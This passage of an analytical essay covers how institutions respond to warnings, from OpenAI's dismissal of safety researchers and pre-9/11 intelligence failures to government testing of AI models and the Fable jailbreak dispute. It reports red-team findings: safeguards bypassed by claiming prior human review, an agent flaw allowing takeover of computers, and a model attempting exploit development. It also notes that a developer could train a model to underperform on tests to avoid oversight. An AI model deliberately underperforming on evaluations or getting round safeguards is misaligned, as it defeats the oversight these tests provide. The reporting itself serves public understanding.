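| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job"; he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's e-mail | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting; she had asked for its removal, opened one sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes |
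| Balesni | None stated in the letter | He kept his managers informed and took sensitive details out of material before sharing it |

Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's written reasoning closely enough to notice bad behavior. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The three denied being the source of a September article in The Information about a less monitorable technique in OpenAI's Astra model, and argued that the leak had hurt their work. They had also heard rumors that they had shared a memo written for the board, but OpenAI had never raised this with them, so they had no chance to respond.

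OpenAI said in an October 9 statement that a thorough investigation had found that the three fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as adding that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) notes, however, that the Journal's first report described the allegation as sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

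OpenAI has not said publicly which policies the researchers broke, when it adopted them, what information was involved or who received it. It is also not publicly known whether other employees did the same things and kept their jobs. The dates matter most because OpenAI called the policies clear, while the researchers wrote that the company was developing them "in real time" during an unprecedented investigation. A dated copy of the policies and a record of what each person shared could settle much of the dispute.

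OpenAI's account is plausible in some respects. Wang agrees that she opened a sensitive e-mail meant for an executive, so at least one of the underlying events happened. The dismissals could not have suppressed the main findings about Hugging Face, because OpenAI and METR had already published them in August. A company that lets outside auditors in must also be able to trust the employees who decide what the auditors see. OpenAI's silence proves little, since employers often avoid discussing dismissals publicly because of privacy and legal risk.

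Those reasons do not explain why OpenAI, by Korbak's account, told him the charge only orally. Putting it in writing would have let him answer it without revealing anything to the public. The same is true of the memo.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict auditors' access. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had already released a letter citing reports that OpenAI may have limited an independent audit of the breach. Three days later, according to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. If OpenAI keeps that promise, it will weaken the researchers' suspicion considerably.

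Whatever OpenAI's motive was, the effect on other employees depends on what they think the rule is. They can obey even a strict rule and still report a weakness, as long as they know what the rule is. If they don't know what their colleagues did wrong, the safest course is to avoid outside evaluators and sensitive subjects. The researchers asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside organizations. An explanation would help even if all three deserved to lose their jobs.

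OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to a report by The Information that The Decoder recounted in *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner says, in an account discussed in *OpenAI #8*, that he had earlier angered the company with a memo about its poor security, and that the alleged leak was the official reason for his firing. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former xAI engineer sued in California, claiming the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot Grok. In each case, the public has a former employee's account and an employer with its own reasons for disputing it. Repeated disputes like these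 are a reason to want such dismissals independently checked, but they can't show who was right in any of them.

### Reports from outsiders

An organization can ignore outsiders without discrediting them. Business Standard reported that independent security researchers told the New York Times they had found bugs in 2026 that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications. The researchers said other weaknesses would have exposed the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations, and that OpenAI initially disregarded them. OpenAI replied that it acts on such reports immediately.

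Both sides may be describing their experience accurately. Large companies receive many reports from strangers, and a lot of them are worthless. Suppose a company gets 1,000 reports, of which 20 are real. If its reviewers, working quickly, recognize 90% of the real ones and wrongly pass 5% of the rest, its engineers will receive 18 real weaknesses mixed with 49 false alarms, and the reviewers will turn away two people who were right. To the company, this could look like prompt action on every credible report.

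That defense has limits here, because a stranger who can show a company its own internal messages has already proved the weakness, whoever they are. If the researchers included that kind of evidence in their first reports, OpenAI had no good reason to disregard those reports. The claim about the delay depends on the researchers' account, and the dated correspondence would show whether it is right.

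### When the reporter's record is evidence

A tester's track record is relevant to whether a report is right, but it can matter much less once someone has repeated the attack. Suppose one tester's past reports have proved right 90% of the time and another's only 20%. If nobody has checked their latest reports, a manager should believe the first tester much more readily. Now suppose a colleague repeats the attack in each report, and that each repeat would work 95% of the time if the weakness is real and 1% of the time if it isn't. If the attack works, the probability that the weakness is real rises to about 99.9% for the first tester and 96% for the second, so the difference between them falls from 70 percentage points to about four.

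A bad record is therefore a good reason to check a report, but a poor reason to reject one that someone has confirmed. It matters more when nobody can repeat the observation, such as what a manager said in a private meeting. Dzakovic's allegation that his managers suppressed write-ups was of this kind, but other testers could and did check whether weapons got through airport checkpoints.

A tester's motive deserves even less weight than their past accuracy. A tester who hopes to embarrass a manager has a reason to exaggerate, but also a reason to look hard for real weaknesses. The useful response is to rerun the attack and examine the claims that would be easy to exaggerate, such as the estimated damage.

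An organization can investigate a possible breach of confidentiality without delaying the repair if it gives the two jobs to different people. If the team is large enough to keep the reporter anonymous, whoever assesses the finding should get the evidence without the reporter's name. The deadline for the assessment should not depend on the disciplinary case. If the organization removes the reporter's access, it should first preserve their notes and assign someone else to retest the weakness.

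One way to judge whether the discipline is fair is to ask how the organization would have treated someone who broke the same rule to share good news. If employees regularly tell outside partners about impressive unreleased results without objection, a colleague dismissed for telling them about a failure is being punished for disclosing the failure rather than for breaking the rule. If the organization dismisses people in both cases, it is probably enforcing secrecy.

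### What protects AI staff who report

In June 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, asking for a "right to warn." They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They wanted companies to let employees raise risks anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.

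California met part of that request with SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law forbids developers of the most powerful models to punish certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the danger is illegal. Roughly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law also covers reports that a developer has violated SB 53 itself, which requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

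SB 53's whistleblower protection applies only to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who happens to find a weakness may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking. To be protected under SB 53, the employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. That list doesn't include METR, journalists or researchers at other developers, so SB 53 may not protect Korbak's conversations with METR even if his account is correct in every detail.

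In court, an employee who reported through a protected channel would need to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A general reference to a breach of trust would be unlikely to meet that standard.

Protection elsewhere is uneven. The European Union's whistleblower directive was due to cover reports of AI Act violations from August 2026. In the United States, senators introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 that would cover reports of security weaknesses as well as violations of law. SB 53's employment protections do not help independent security researchers, who are not employees. Many companies promise not to sue outsiders who follow their disclosure rules, but this doesn't oblige anyone to read the report.

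## Why intelligence agencies failed to adapt to warnings they had accepted

Even when testers keep their jobs and convince the people in charge, the weakness may stay open. American intelligence agencies before September 11, 2001, are a well-documented example, although most of their warnings came from spies, earlier attacks and official studies rather than red teams. In December 1998 George Tenet, who ran the CIA and nominally led the other intelligence agencies, wrote "We are at war" in a memo about Osama bin Laden, the leader of al Qaeda, and said he wanted no money or people spared. On the day of the attacks, nearly three years later, only five analysts were working on bin Laden.

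Both figures come from *Spying Blind* (2007), political scientist Amy Zegart's study of the CIA and FBI. She argues that officials understood the danger years in advance and knew their agencies had to change, but could not change them enough.

### Why the agencies changed so little

Zegart distinguishes change from adaptation. An agency adapts only if its changes are large, individually or together, and leave it better suited to the threats it faces. A long list of new programs is therefore little evidence of adaptation. Between 1993 and 2001 the FBI tripled its counterterrorism budget and doubled the number of agents on terrorism cases, but at the time of the September 11 attacks only 6% of its staff worked on terrorism.

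Some obstacles were internal. Staff became attached to routines that had worked against the Soviet Union or bank robbers, and specialization kept each office from knowing what the others knew. In *Implementing Change* (2011), Zegart borrows Vaughan's term "structural secrecy" for this and notes that actual secrecy makes the problem worse in intelligence work. In the summer of 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that bin Laden might be sending people to American flight schools. Agents in Minneapolis detained a suspicious flight student, Zacarias Moussaoui, and the New York office began looking for two al Qaeda members who turned out to be hijackers. The agents on each case did not know about the other two.

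Elected officials had little reason to intervene because voters rarely reward a president for improving the CIA's personnel system, just as they did not reward spending on flood control. Authority was also fragmented. Tenet's office controlled less than 20% of the intelligence budget and the secretary of defense controlled the rest, so any bill to centralize power had to get past the congressional committees that protected the Pentagon's interests. Reform attempts failed in 1992 and 1996. When Tenet required officers to serve in another agency before promotion to senior rank, every agency, including the CIA, ignored him.

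### What happened to 340 recommendations

Officials can easily claim after a disaster that they saw it coming, so Zegart looked for proposals written beforehand. She had already examined these failed reforms in *An Empirical Analysis of Failed Intelligence Reforms Before September 11* (2006). The book covers 12 unclassified studies published between 1991 and 2001 by official commissions, government bodies and think tanks.

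She began with 14 studies that congressional investigators had listed, removed seven that were classified, too late or about other agencies, and added five more. The 12 studies made 559 recommendations. She dropped 20 that proposed no action or dealt narrowly with saving money, and another 25 because she could not establish what had happened to them. That left 514, of which 340 concerned intelligence.

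Zegart coded each recommendation using government documents and interviews with people who had worked on the studies or in the affected agencies. She required at least two sources per recommendation. If sources disagreed about whether an agency had carried it out fully or only partly, she counted it as fully carried out.

| Outcome before the attacks | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully carried out | 35 | 10% |
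| Partly carried out | 30 | 9% |
| Carried out to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

In *9/11* (2007), a blog post answering the charge of hindsight bias, Zegart added that most of the 35 successes were suggestions to study a problem further. She also stressed that 84% of the recommendations dealt with four problems the official inquiries identified again after the attacks: personnel and information sharing, coordination between agencies, setting priorities, and recruiting spies. The match is a little less impressive than it looks, because the congressional investigators knew the earlier studies and may have borrowed their diagnosis.

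Lack of time does not explain why 268 of the 340 recommendations led to no action. Five of the studies appeared in 1999 or later, and they contributed 59 recommendations. Even if agencies acted on none of those 59, they still did nothing about 209 of the 281 older ones, or 74%.

The coding has weaknesses. Only five of the 75 officials Zegart interviewed for the book spoke on the record, so outsiders cannot easily check her judgments. She expected people close to the process to exaggerate progress, but someone whose report had been ignored might understate it. Several studies also made nearly the same proposal, such as the six that urged more temporary postings between agencies, so the failure of one idea could count several times.

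A more basic objection is that some of the advice may have been bad. *Intelligent Design*, a 2008 review in Foreign Affairs, argued that Zegart never admits this. She does concede that some proposals look shortsighted in retrospect, but her count weights good and bad ones equally. No agency could have followed all 12 studies, since nine recommended putting more effort into human spying and one recommended less. The 79% figure is good evidence that the government rarely acted on advice about intelligence, but it does not measure how many dangerous faults remained.

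### Accepting a warning without acting on it

Better evidence might persuade a manager who objects that a test was unrealistic, but it helps much less when an agency's leaders already accept the warning. Those leaders need the authority to move people and money, and staff who know how to do the new work.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether leaders have fully accepted a warning, because they can believe in a danger enough to give a speech about it without being willing to cut another program to address it. CIA Director George Tenet told Congress every year that terrorism was a serious threat, and President Clinton mentioned it in every State of the Union address from 1994. The 9/11 Commission suspected that their acceptance was incomplete, concluding that officials had not fully understood how many people al Qaeda might kill, or how soon.

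The FBI's experience after the attacks is better evidence for Zegart, because by then nobody doubted the threat. Robert Mueller, who had become director a week before the attacks, made modern computers one of his priorities and had strong support from Congress and the White House. In February 2005 he told Congress that the bureau's electronic filing system was two years late, had cost $170 million and did not work. Large software projects often fail, but the Justice Department's review found that the FBI had never developed the management or the skills to run one.

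Attention from senior leaders may also achieve less than they think. Senior Clinton officials met daily around the end of 1999 to prevent attacks during the millennium celebrations, and some later credited those meetings with saving lives. But the arrest that exposed a plot to bomb Los Angeles airport happened because Diana Dean, a customs inspector whose agency had not been put on alert, noticed a nervous driver coming off a ferry.

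### The CIA and Khalid al-Mihdhar

In January 2000 the CIA watched a meeting of suspected al Qaeda members in Malaysia. It considered the meeting important enough to send regular updates to its director, George Tenet, as well as to the head of the FBI and the president's national security adviser. One of the men there was Khalid al-Mihdhar, who later helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

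| Date | What the CIA knew or did | What it failed to do |
|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | Learned al-Mihdhar's full name, his passport number and that he had a U.S. visa | Follow him and two companions after they flew to Bangkok; put him on the State Department's watch list |
| March 2000 | Learned that one companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had entered the United States | Put him on the watch list; tell the FBI |
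| January 2001 | Linked the other companion to the bombing of the warship USS Cole, which killed 17 sailors | Put al-Mihdhar on the watch list while he was abroad and the United States could have kept him out |
| June 2001 | Showed FBI agents in New York a photograph of al-Mihdhar | Tell them about his visa |
| August 23, 2001 | Put both men on the watch list and told the FBI | Act in time; the attacks came 19 days later |

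Zegart traces these failures to the way the CIA divided its work. Each field office covered a territory, so the Malaysian office watched the men in Malaysia and the Bangkok office took over in Thailand, but nobody was responsible for the handover or for finding the men again once they were lost. At headquarters, the head of the unit tracking bin Laden still thought the men were under surveillance in Malaysia days after they had vanished. Although the CIA had believed the warning, one employee told investigators that it was "not incumbent" even on that unit to put such people on the watch list.

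Zegart writes that the CIA was not in the habit of putting al Qaeda members on the watch list. *Intelligent Design* disputes this, describing the lapse as a failure to apply well-established and frequently used procedures. The congressional inquiry found a December 1999 memo with general guidance on the watch list, but no regular program for adding names and no consistent standard for whom to add. Several officers said they had received no formal training. The CIA therefore had a procedure for the list, but not one reliable enough to get al-Mihdhar onto it unless someone took a special interest in him.

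The review is right about another of Zegart's claims. She counts 11 chances the CIA had to disrupt the plot and concludes that it failed 100% of the time, but a list of only missed chances will always give that result. A fair failure rate would also include the chances the agencies took, such as when they helped break up terrorist cells in about 20 countries after 1997.

### Whether the reforms would have stopped the attacks

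Al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi would not have been hard to find. They lived in San Diego under their real names, al-Hazmi was in the telephone directory, and both were in contact with an FBI informant. On the night of September 11, an FBI office found al-Mihdhar's correct address in public records within a few hours. Al-Hazmi also met members of at least three of the four hijacking teams, so following him could have exposed most of the plot.

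The FBI would still have had to open an investigation, then find the men, then learn about the plot by watching them. If it had a 70% chance of succeeding at each step, it would have completed all three about a third of the time. Those odds are guesses, but they show how a failure can be serious and still be far from the sole cause of a disaster. Zegart accepts that nobody will ever know whether the government could have prevented the attacks.

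Joshua Rovner and Austin Long made a broader criticism in *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006), an exchange with Zegart about her article *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies*. They argued that the agencies had given accurate warning of the general threat and good warning of the coming attacks, and that September 11 was therefore a national failure, not an intelligence failure. In *The Future of Intelligence* (2023), Stephen Marrin, a former CIA analyst, similarly locates the problem more in policy, or in its connection with intelligence, than in intelligence itself.

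This criticism supports the first half of Zegart's argument, that leaders had heard the warning. It weakens the second half, because a warned government can also fail to harden cockpits or search passengers, and no reform of the CIA would fix those failures. But the criticism does not account for the al-Mihdhar case, in which the CIA held specific information that another agency needed.

Congress eventually passed a major reform in 2004, creating a director of national intelligence to oversee all the agencies. Pillar (2021), in *Intelligence reorganization in the wake of 9/11 didn't make us any safer*, judged that the reform had, if anything, increased the distance between the agencies. Pillar had been deputy chief of the CIA's Counterterrorist Center, so he had some interest in defending the old system, but Zegart also found in 2007 that the worst deficiencies remained. As at the FAA, carrying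 out recommendations did not guarantee better performance.

### Richard Betts and the limits of reform

Long before the attacks, the political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reorganization could prevent every intelligence failure. He gave three reasons: evidence is ambiguous, people's judgments are ambivalent, and reforms decay after the crisis that prompted them. He also thought the worst failures usually come from leaders who dismiss correct estimates, and less often from analysts who overlook relevant facts.

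Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year worried colleagues predicted war, and every year he told them they were mistaken. He was wrong only twice, or right about 96% of the time, but his forecasts were useless as warnings because they missed both wars.

Sounding the alarm more readily creates the opposite problem, too many false alarms. Suppose an attack comes once in ten years, and a warning system detects it 90% of the time but gives a false alarm in 10% of the other months. Over the decade, the system will produce about 12 false alarms, and only about 7% of its warnings will be real. Israel had this problem in 1973, when its commanders thought an attack more likely in May than in October, the month Egypt and Syria attacked. David Elazar, the chief of staff, had challenged his intelligence officers in May and been wrong, so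 he had little credibility left to challenge them in October.

Fixing one kind of error can encourage another. Senate investigators blamed the American failure to anticipate the 1974 crisis in Cyprus partly on leaders who paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis. A rule to trust finished analysis would have helped then, but it would have done harm in October 1973, when the mistake was largely the reverse and analysts disregarded signs of war because of finished assessments that it was unlikely.

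Betts argues that some intelligence failures are inevitable, but this does not excuse the agencies, because any particular failure can still be avoidable. If agencies face 20 serious plots and have a 10% chance of missing each one, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. Cutting the miss rate to 5% lowers that chance only to 64%, but the expected number of successful plots falls from two to one. Zegart makes much the same reply to Betts, arguing that even the best intelligence system will fail sometimes, but that the American agencies were nowhere near the best.

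Betts is most useful on which reforms to reject. In a later book, which *Intelligent Design* also reviews, he recommends judging a reform by the harm it may do as well as the problems it may fix. Wider sharing of secrets would have helped the FBI find al-Mihdhar, but it also gives a traitor more to steal. In 1994, the FBI had arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow. Zegart's "no action" category does not distinguish a reasoned decision to reject a proposal because of such risks from simple neglect. If an agency records its reasons, others can tell which occurred.

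### Israel's official dissenters

After the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against its own assessments. Its informal name, Ipcha Mistabra, is Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely." Betts called official devil's advocates a mixed blessing. American intelligence had also failed to foresee the war, and he noted that most of the other reforms then proposed in Israel resembled bodies the United States already had.

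The unit still existed when Israel obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack from Gaza. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli officers had held the document, about 40 pages long, for more than a year. It described a rocket barrage, drones to knock out the cameras and automatic guns along the border, and gunmen crossing by paraglider, on motorcycles and on foot. Many officers thought this was beyond Hamas's abilities. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence agency warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for the Gaza border praised her work but considered the scenario imaginary. On October 7, Hamas and its allies carried out an attack that closely resembled the plan and killed about 1,200 people.

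The colonel had a point, since armed groups write many plans they cannot carry out. But a group that rehearses a plan is more likely to be serious about it than one that only writes it down, so the exercise should have raised his estimate. Even if he still thought an attack unlikely, a chance of just 5% that the plan was real might have justified keeping more troops near the border.

The failure to anticipate Hamas's attack came mostly from disbelief, unlike the failures Zegart describes. Israel's devil's advocate unit was supposed to counter disbelief, but it did not overturn the assumption that Hamas was unwilling or unable to attack on this scale. One limitation of the role is that if a unit must object to every assessment, leaders can learn from its arguments but not from the fact that it disagrees. If the unit is free to agree, and objects to, say, 60% of wrong assessments and 20% of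 right ones, each objection triples the odds that the assessment is wrong.

Even then, leaders have to judge the dispute, and Betts observes that leaders who are not experts have difficulty deciding between experts who disagree. They may side with the larger group, which is usually the one the unit was created to challenge.

### Team B

An official challenger can also be wrong. In the 1970s, critics including the strategist Albert Wohlstetter accused American intelligence of underestimating how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. The criticism had some basis, and in 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders examine the agency's secret evidence and write competing estimates. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, studied Soviet aims. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led the panel, and its members already took a darker view of the Soviet Union than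 the CIA did.

Team B concluded that the CIA had seriously underestimated the Soviet threat, but several of Team B's own estimates were much too high. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number of about 235. It also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. An analyst who reasons this way can treat even a lack of evidence as a sign of danger, so no observation could show that the danger is smaller than feared.

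The exercise was a poor test of the CIA's estimates because its organizers recruited people who were likely to find them too low. A second panel of people who suspected that the estimates were too high would have made the comparison fairer. Bush could also have asked both sides for forecasts that later events could check, such as the number of bombers in each of the next five years. By 1981 his successors would have known which side deserved more trust on that question.

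## How governments handle AI test results

The CIA could have repaired its own watch list, but when a government tests a company's AI model, officials may find a weakness, believe the finding and still have no power to make the company fix it.

| Government | Who tests | Who receives the results | Who can compel a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A Commerce Department center, by agreement with developers; security agencies under a June 2026 order | Developers and other agencies; the public sees some | No agency in general, though the Commerce Department has used export controls |
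| California | Developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services; the public gets summaries | The attorney general, if a developer breaks the law or its own safety framework |
| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute, by agreement with developers | Developers and often the public | No one |
| European Union | Developers; the European Commission may also test | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission |

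### The American testing center

The American center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets measurement standards. It began under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's first agreements, which gave it access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release.

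The Trump administration has renamed the center twice. The latest change probably follows the government's adoption of "super intelligence" as its term for AI, which Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. NIST's page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations among the center's duties, but no power to demand a model or order a repair.

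Developers have fixed some of the flaws the center found. Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that Anthropic said it had patched weaknesses that let testers bypass its safeguards, for example by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request. OpenAI described a flaw in its ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

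Reporting a weakness privately makes sense until it is fixed, since publishing it would help attackers. But the public learned of these repairs from the companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. An outsider therefore usually cannot tell whether a finding has been resolved.

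The center became more secretive in 2026 even as it gained access to more models. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that included testing in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the reason was unclear and that neither the department nor the White House had responded to its questions.

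The administration then reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. DIGITIMES's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* credits the story to The Wall Street Journal. Members of both parties objected. On June 30, the office of Senator Budd, a Republican, released a letter asking that publication resume (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the order, the missing documents and the reported removal of two of the center's leaders, Collin Burns and Chris Fall.

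The halt was partial. NIST has since listed assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, but no comparable assessment of an American model. The center also tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 with Britain's institute. In the preliminary results that Khanna (2026) quotes, the model's safeguards did "not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development." There is no evidence that this result prompted Moonshot to remove cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

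The center has a good reason to treat American and Chinese models differently. It can contact Anthropic directly about a weakness, but it has no agreement with Z.ai, so publication may be its only way to warn anyone. The result is still odd for American customers, who can read their government's assessments of Chinese models but not of the models they are more likely to use.

### The report NIST did not publish

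Will Knight reported in WIRED in August 2025 that NIST withheld a set of red-team findings from the public before President Trump returned to office (*Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety*).

In October 2024, a few dozen AI researchers spent two days testing AI systems at a computer security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes such tests. The targets included Meta's Llama language model, a tool for making video avatars and a product meant to protect AI systems from attack. The researchers found 139 new ways to make the systems leak personal data, produce misinformation, help plan cyberattacks or otherwise misbehave.

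The testers used NIST's own guide to the risks of generative AI and found that NIST had defined some of its risk categories too vaguely for a tester to apply. Those vague categories are a fault in the guide whatever the attack rate, so this finding was probably more valuable than the count of 139, which is hard to interpret without the number of attempts or the seriousness of each failure.

NIST finished the report near the end of Biden's term. Anonymous sources told Knight that it was one of several AI documents the agency withheld for fear of clashing with the incoming administration. One former insider said that publishing papers had become very difficult even under Biden, and compared the subject to research on climate change or cigarettes. NIST and the Commerce Department did not respond to Knight, so there is no official explanation to compare with the sources' account.

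If the sources are right, staff held back the report because they expected their next superiors to dislike it, so nobody in the new administration had to suppress it. Their expectation was reasonable enough, since the administration told NIST in its July 2025 AI plan to remove misinformation from its risk framework. But in the same plan, the administration also called for outside experts to test AI systems for security weaknesses, which is much of what the Arlington teams had done. NIST could have published the security findings and the criticism of its guide, and left the disputed categories for later.

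### The June 2026 order on pre-release testing

President Trump was due to sign an order on AI testing on May 21, 2026, with technology executives in the Oval Office, but he canceled the ceremony hours beforehand. According to Lawfare, which covers national security law, calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders reportedly led to the cancellation. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead," meaning America's lead in AI.

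Trump signed a revised AI order on June 2. It gives the government up to 30 days with each new model, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Politico called the change a victory for the industry, as quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), security agencies design a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." A developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory license or approval.

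The order is much vaguer about what happens after a bad result. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate." The developer has no duty to fix anything, and the order doesn't mention a retest or a public report. The benchmark also covers only hacking, so it would not identify a model unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the review might be too short to identify the risks. If testers have the same chance of finding a particular weakness each day and need 60 days on average, they would find it within 30 days about 39% of the time (1 − e^(−30/60)) and within 90 days about 78% of the time. A shorter review could still be worth accepting if developers would have refused a longer one, because the scheme depends on their consent.

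On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework for these reviews. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date. The text was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

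Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to do badly on them and escape the "covered" designation. But publishing the rules about who must be told of a failure and what they should do next wouldn't help a developer do this.

In September the White House added another voluntary agreement, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised stronger internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the pact "morally binding" and that nobody announced any way to enforce it.

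### The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

On June 12, ten days after the administration signed a voluntary order, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

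A jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, prompted the letter. The government and Anthropic agree that someone found a jailbreak for Fable, but they agree on little else.

| Question | The government's account, as Sacks gave it | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What did the jailbreak produce? | Help that could make a cyber weapon work | A handful of minor software weaknesses that the government already knew about |
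| Was Fable unusual? | The vulnerability was grave enough to justify withdrawal | Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same weaknesses |
| Was the letter necessary? | Yes; Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | No; the jailbreak was narrow |

The tester was reportedly Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little reason to exaggerate. But Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those of other public models. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the ban (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

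The public evidence better supports the critics' view that the response was disproportionate. Withdrawing Fable took the product away from every customer, and it protected almost nobody if attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5. The government has published no evidence that Fable helped attackers more than its rivals did.

The government had reason to worry about more than the weaknesses Amazon found. Anthropic had warned about Mythos's hacking ability and presented Fable as a safer version of it. If the safeguards were what made Fable safer, a successful jailbreak suggested that others might release more of that ability. This risk would have justified a quick retest and perhaps a temporary limit on access, but it is weaker support for a worldwide shutdown with no published standard for ending it.

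On June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable stayed offline. Restoring the stronger model first, which critics found absurd, makes more sense if officials were mainly concerned about who had access. Fable was for the general public, and Mythos would go to users the officials had approved. In a letter that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work on the government's concerns had "yielded significant progress," so the pressure seems to have led to some fixes.

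OpenAI announced on the same day that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers at the administration's request. OpenAI judged that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold. The request weakens the charge that officials were only pursuing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court. The charge still has some support because Anthropic received an order rather than a request, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated that order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

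The order's legal basis was uncertain too. Export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and the Commerce Department can impose a license requirement by letter, without the usual public comment. But using a model over the internet may not count as an export. Rozenshtein finds the government's theory plausible on its face, while an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the rules a strained fit. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June letter turned the later framework into a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only," because developers now know what could happen if they decline a review.

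### California and New York

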